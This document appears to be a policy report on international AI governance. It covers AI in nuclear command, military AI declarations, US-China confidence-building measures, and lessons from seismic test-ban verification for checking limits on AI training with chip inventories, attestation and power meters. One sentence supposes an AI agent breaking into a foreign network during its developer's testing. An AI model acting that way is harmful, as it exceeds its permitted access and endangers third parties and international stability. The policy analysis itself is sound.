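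### AI in nuclear command

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. They failed to agree on excluding it from nuclear command, according to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024). Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and heads of government can evidently make a promise of this kind quickly when they give up little by making it.

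The 2024 statement covers the final decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. War on the Rocks warns that AI used for early warning could distort leaders' view of a threat or report one that doesn't exist, and that AI advice could push them towards escalation. If a US or Chinese president ordered a nuclear strike because software had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack, that country would still have kept its promise.

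Kahl would add a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. That would address the fear that an AI-assisted cyberattack could disable a country's ability to retaliate. The two governments could also promise never to treat an AI warning as confirmed until both a separate sensor and a human analyst had checked it. They could make both promises at a single summit.

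Neither side could verify these promises, because each would have to open its most secret systems to the other. Sun adds that in many systems humans do little more than give formal approval and have no real chance to intervene. The promises would still be useful if they led military planners to check their own systems more carefully, but outsiders could not tell whether that had happened.

A convincing deepfake of the other country's defence minister on the hotline could cause the kind of crisis that the line exists to prevent. Kahl wants both governments to pledge never to use AI to imitate each other's official communications, and to agree on ways to verify a voice or a written message. Verification matters more, since the fake could come from a criminal group or a third country, which the pledge would not bind.

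### Declarations and summits

Political declarations are broader than any of these measures and usually less specific. The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 calls for states to review military AI for legality, test it throughout its life and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. War on the Rocks described it in 2024 as the first international agreement on military use of AI. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China has not. An early version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States left that out of the version that other states endorsed.

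Support at the summits on responsible military AI has declined among the countries that matter most, the United States and China. They backed the statement in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more practical "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that only 35 of 85 countries signed at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and that the United States and China both declined.

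China's stated position was close to what such texts usually contain. It called for weapons to remain under human control and for compliance with international humanitarian law, but it wanted the United Nations to have a role and any standards to rest on broad consensus. A government that refuses to sign may therefore still accept the principles, but other states have no agreed wording to hold Washington or Beijing to.

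### Do voluntary measures fail when states need them most?

Russia's behaviour before and after the 2022 invasion is good evidence that states can stop cooperating with confidence-building measures during a dispute. China has also stopped answering during disputes. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. Beijing refused, although the two ministries had had a direct telephone link for fifteen years.

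Binding agreements often fail under the same strain, though. Russia suspended New START in 2023 despite its legal obligations, but promised to keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The notifications outlasted the treaty's inspections, probably because both countries benefited from not mistaking a test for an attack.

A warning channel can help when one side has just had an accident and neither side wants a fight. Many of the AI incidents that experts fear are of this kind, such as an agent that breaks into a foreign network while its developer is testing it. A channel cannot stop a government that has decided to start a war, and that government may cut the channel or use it to lie.

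The US-China channel would be more likely to survive a dispute if its staff used it every week. They could exchange routine notices and test messages, as the risk reduction centres did, so that a call would not look like a concession. Separating the channel from the trade talks through which the governments set it up would also help. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, Washington tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The summit went ahead, but a worse trade dispute could interrupt the AI dialogue for reasons unrelated to safety.

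### Could they take the place of binding limits?

Puscas reports that several groups of states, including the Non-Aligned Movement, have told the CCW's experts that confidence-building measures on autonomous weapons must not replace a binding instrument. Pakistan argued that the measures complement legal rules and make sense only alongside them. Britain replied that states would need the measures even if they adopted a treaty, because legal text alone cannot reduce the risks. Russia has supported them without linking them to a treaty.

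It is reasonable to worry that confidence-building measures will substitute for binding rules, because governments that oppose such rules can cite a new hotline or set of guidelines as proof that they are acting. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating these measures can become an end in itself. The CCW's eleven guiding principles of 2019 are a fair example, since seven years later the parties still have not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

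Earlier history, however, gives some evidence that one agreement need not reduce states' willingness to reach another. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963 and the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than seven weeks later, though the Cuban missile crisis probably explains both.

Treaty supporters have little to lose if Washington and Beijing start with an incident channel, because the realistic alternative is no agreement at all. Chan calls a US-China arms-control treaty on AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

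The downside could be greater at the CCW, where many states want a binding agreement, because the experts could end up recommending only voluntary guidelines. States that want a treaty could avoid this by arranging notifications and exercises directly between governments or armed forces, and reserving the experts' few weeks of meetings for prohibitions and restrictions.

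## Can verification be tested before a treaty is written?

Seismologists designed and tested much of the monitoring system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before governments negotiated its text. Researchers could start similar trials now of methods for detecting a large AI training run. They can do much less for autonomous weapons, because compliance depends on software that is easily changed.

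### The Group of Scientific Experts

Governments began discussing in 1958 how to tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. That year Britain proposed a network of 160 to 170 seismic posts on land, but it was never built. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that by 1973 two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, had concluded that occasional expert meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system.

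Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, recalls in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) that it covered only seismology, "for political reasons", and that governments did not regard its work as a commitment to negotiate. That probably made it easier for rivals to take part, and both the United States and the Soviet Union sent experts. The group met for four weeks a year, twice as long as the CCW's experts on autonomous weapons, while hundreds of people built and ran stations in their own countries.

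By 1978 the group had settled on a basic design of more than fifty stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to analyse it. The group then ran three large trials.

| Trial | Stations and countries | Data centres | What the experts tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Exchanging short summaries of each signal |
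| April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries, for 42 days | The same three and Canberra | Exchanging full recordings as well |
| January 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations; 60 countries took part | One, near Washington | Running the system continuously |

The 1991 trial revealed many faults. According to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), about a fifth of the signals arrived after the deadline, and analysts matched fewer than half of all signals to an event. All four centres reported the same event only about 40% of the time. After fifteen years, the group had not studied how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. But its members found these problems while they could still redesign the system, and the third trial used a single centre.

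Governments negotiated the treaty between 1994 and 1996 and based its seismic network on the group's design. In early 2002, programmers finished transferring the trial centre's software to the treaty organisation in Vienna. The seismic system was also a model for the treaty's other networks, which detect sound in air and water and sample the air for radioactive traces.

### Why twenty years is too long for AI

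The seismologists had two advantages that AI researchers lack. Seismic waves travel through rock today as they did in 1976, so a good measurement from one trial was still useful in the next. Earthquakes also gave the group test signals, so no government had to reveal anything about its weapons to take part.

Six and a half years passed between the first two seismic trials. AI chips and training methods can change a great deal in that time, and a compute threshold could be obsolete by the end of it. Testing AI verification would also require signals from the machines that companies and governments most want to keep private.

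An AI trial could be much smaller than the seismic trials. Two governments could each test a method for monitoring chips on a single cluster, whereas the seismic network needed stations on every continent. *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a paper from the Norwegian seismic research institute NORSAR, reports that recruiting countries for the third trial took much longer than expected.

### What could inspectors check?

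If a treaty required states to declare every training run above a certain size, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. The table combines late-2024 estimates from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with more recent work.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
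| Chip inventory | Who owns which chips, and where | Smuggled chips and older ones that nobody registered | A register could start within a year |
| Data-centre declarations and inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Undeclared sites, and what the chips compute | Possible now |
| Satellite images and power-grid data | Large buildings and heavy electricity use | Small or shared sites, and what the chips compute | Possible now |
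| Power meters on site | Patterns typical of training | Other work with a similar pattern, and some disguised training | Early experiments and simulations |
| Hardware attestation | A chip's signed record of its location or work | Forgeries, if someone has extracted the chip's secret key | At least two years of development |
| Checks on training records | Whether a declared job ran as described | Computing time that nobody checked | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

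New chips are the easiest to inventory because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of chips are already in use, however, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Inspectors could sample the chips at a declared site instead of counting them all. If 5% were missing, checking for 60 chosen at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

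*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now but labour-intensive, and inspectors can't watch a site continuously. It cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of audit, which includes continuous monitoring to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

Satellites can help find undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work for those with more than 50,000 chips, but they expect tracking the chips to be more reliable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. A small team developing a more efficient training method would be very hard to detect by satellite.

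In hardware attestation, a chip, or a secure processor attached to it, signs a statement about itself with a secret key. Servers at known sites can check the chip's location by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a major state. They estimate that developing a secure add-on for location checks would take one to two years, and that producing and fitting it would take about another year.

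An inspector could check training records by rerunning part of a declared job and comparing the results. The aim is to show that too little unchecked computing time remains for a forbidden run. For example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, that is enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, the site would need about 19 months to reach 10^25 operations, but ten such sites working together would need less than two.

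*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another check on the records. A device on a data centre's outside connection would store time-stamped hashes, short codes that change if the data change, of all traffic. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matches those hashes. The device would not detect a data centre that inspectors had never found.

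*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements. Most rely on on-site inspectors, but only half include monitoring devices on the chips. Favoring inspectors is sensible while most of the devices are unproven.

### Can a power meter detect hidden training?

Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to identify training by its power use if a well-resourced state was trying to hide it. Two newer experiments are more encouraging.

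In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. He trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, such as answering users' requests, so that it would flag anything else. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

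One alarm is too few to establish a false-alarm rate. If the estimated rate were right and each of 10,000 chips were monitored separately, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine the signals before acting. The experiment also used a tiny model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

The recordings of permitted work are another weak point. If inspectors leave out a permitted task, the detector may raise constant false alarms, which makes the mistake obvious. But if the operator corrupts the recordings, the detector can silently miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need to control the recording process as well as guard the sensor.

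A single power meter for a whole data centre would be less intrusive. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for that rhythm in simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method needed five minutes of readings to detect at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

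Even with the best disguise tested, the method caught 87% of runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Across 200 monitored sites, that rate would produce about 73 false alarms a year, which an inspectorate could probably investigate. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

The other 13% of runs went undetected for the day. Monitoring for a week would not necessarily catch them, because a disguise that works one day may work every day. Other machinery with the same rhythm can also cause false alarms. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

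### Access that reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access that lets inspectors confirm a state's compliance can also reveal its vulnerabilities to a rival. If every level of access is either too little to prove compliance or too much to be safe, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

Daley applies this argument to AI. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance. An inspector checking a biological laboratory has to go inside, where there may be commercial secrets. A training cluster is between the two. It is big enough to find, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who checks how busy the chips are could learn how much computing power a country could mobilise in a crisis.

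Daley argues that better analysis can make this problem worse, even though it gets more out of less data, because the software that finds a forbidden training run in a power record may also reveal a company's research schedule. A government that fears this will share less data. Its rival is then less certain and asks for more access, which increases the first government's fear. Data handed over today could also reveal more in five years, when the rival has better software.

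Daley therefore wants monitoring to have what he calls filterability. The system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what was collected, kept and passed on. Kimpson's sensor produced about 35 gigabytes of data a day from one chip, but a sealed device could analyse those data on site and send out only a "yes" or "no".

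Even daily yes-or-no answers can reveal, for example, when a laboratory changes its routine. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and that nobody has shown filtering would work across a whole inspection system against a hostile state.

Filtering also requires both sides to trust the filter. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would instead have its technical body pass everything it received to the United States and China. Each could then reach its own conclusions without relying on the inspectors' judgement, but each would also get the raw data that Daley wants to protect.

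If states don't trust any monitoring system, they could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Barnett considers this a last resort because it would also end the chips' commercial use. The inspections would reveal very little, though, because chips without power aren't doing any work that inspectors could spy on.

### What a trial could look like

Daley suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises, run in short cycles that participants can revise. The design below is a hypothetical example.

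1. The United States and China each set aside a test cluster of about 1,000 chips at home. Each declares that its cluster only answers users' requests.
2. They agree on one claim to check: "No training ran on this cluster in the past hour."
3. For 60 days, a separate team in each country secretly runs training in 300 randomly chosen hours and leaves the other 1,140 hours clean. The monitoring team has to say which hours were which.
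4. A third team sees only what the monitoring system sends out, and tries to work out which of four models the cluster was running. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a score of 60% would mean that the system leaks.
5. The governments exchange their methods and error rates, fix the worst problems and repeat the exercise six months later with newer chips.

A short trial can make a weak system look perfect. If the monitors caught all 300 hidden runs, the two governments could be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below 1%. Catching all of 30 would show only that it was below about 10%. If there were no false alarms in 1,140 clean hours, the true rate could still be one every 16 days. These figures assume that each hour is an independent test, which is optimistic if the secret team keeps using the same disguise.

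Based on the seismic trials, NORSAR recommends planning the evaluation before anyone builds the system, and using evaluators who understand the system but do not run it. Daley adds that a trusted panel should keep the most sensitive evasion methods secret and publish only its conclusions and margins of error.

If the first round began in January 2027, the two countries could complete four rounds by the end of 2028. But each country would have only the other's report of what happened on the other's cluster. The early rounds could therefore test the method but not whether the other government was honest. A later round could use a cluster in a third country, with both teams present.

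The closest real exercises are the joint tests run by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which included a round on AI agents in 2025. Government institutes from several countries agreed on common tests and compared results, which is useful practice for the second and fifth steps. However, the tests covered how models behave, no operator was trying to deceive the testers, and China was not a member of the network. There seems to have been no public government trial in 2025 or 2026 in which monitors tried to catch hidden training.

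### Why autonomous weapons are harder to check

Almost none of this would help with autonomous weapons, which Scher and Thiergart leave out of their analysis. The model that guides a drone can be small enough to train without a large cluster and to run on a processor inside the drone.

Nuclear inspectors could often measure something that software cannot change. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used neutron detectors to tell one type of missile from another. But a drone that waits for a person's approval can be physically identical to one that doesn't. Researchers are trying to predict what a neural network will do by studying its internals, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think these methods can yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

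Attestation could solve a small part of the problem. A drone's processor could report a hash of its software, and inspectors could confirm that the software matched the version they had tested. This check would be valid only until the next update. Continuous reporting would remain useful for longer, but it could reveal to a rival how many drones a unit has and where they are, which no armed force would accept in wartime.

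Designers could also add a circuit that blocks the weapon from operating until an operator sends a fresh coded signal. Technicians could remove the circuit, but a software update could not. Armed forces would resist adding it because jamming the signal could disable the weapon.

A technical trial could still measure how long it takes to convert a compliant weapon into a forbidden one. Suppose a state has 10,000 drones and replacing a circuit in each one takes two hours. A hundred technicians working eight hours a day would need 25 days, and a rival might notice. If the conversion needs only new software, the state might do it overnight. The CCW's experts could use such measurements to decide which rules would justify inspections, even if they never agree on an inspection system.

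### What could early trials shorten?

Early trials could spare governments years of waiting for verification equipment after they agree on a treaty. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure add-on for location checks could be finished between early 2029 and early 2030 if work began in early 2027. If governments waited until a treaty was signed in 2030, the equipment would not be ready until 2032 or 2033.

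Trials could also narrow disputes about what inspectors can detect, but they cannot settle how much risk a government should accept. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same physics. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise cite the 13% of disguised runs that the simulated power meter failed to detect, while supporters could cite the extra computation the disguise required.

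The test-ban treaty shows how far technical preparation can go without political agreement. Governments negotiated it in less than three years, but thirty years later it is still not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have either not done so or withdrawn their ratification. The monitoring network has operated anyway and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.
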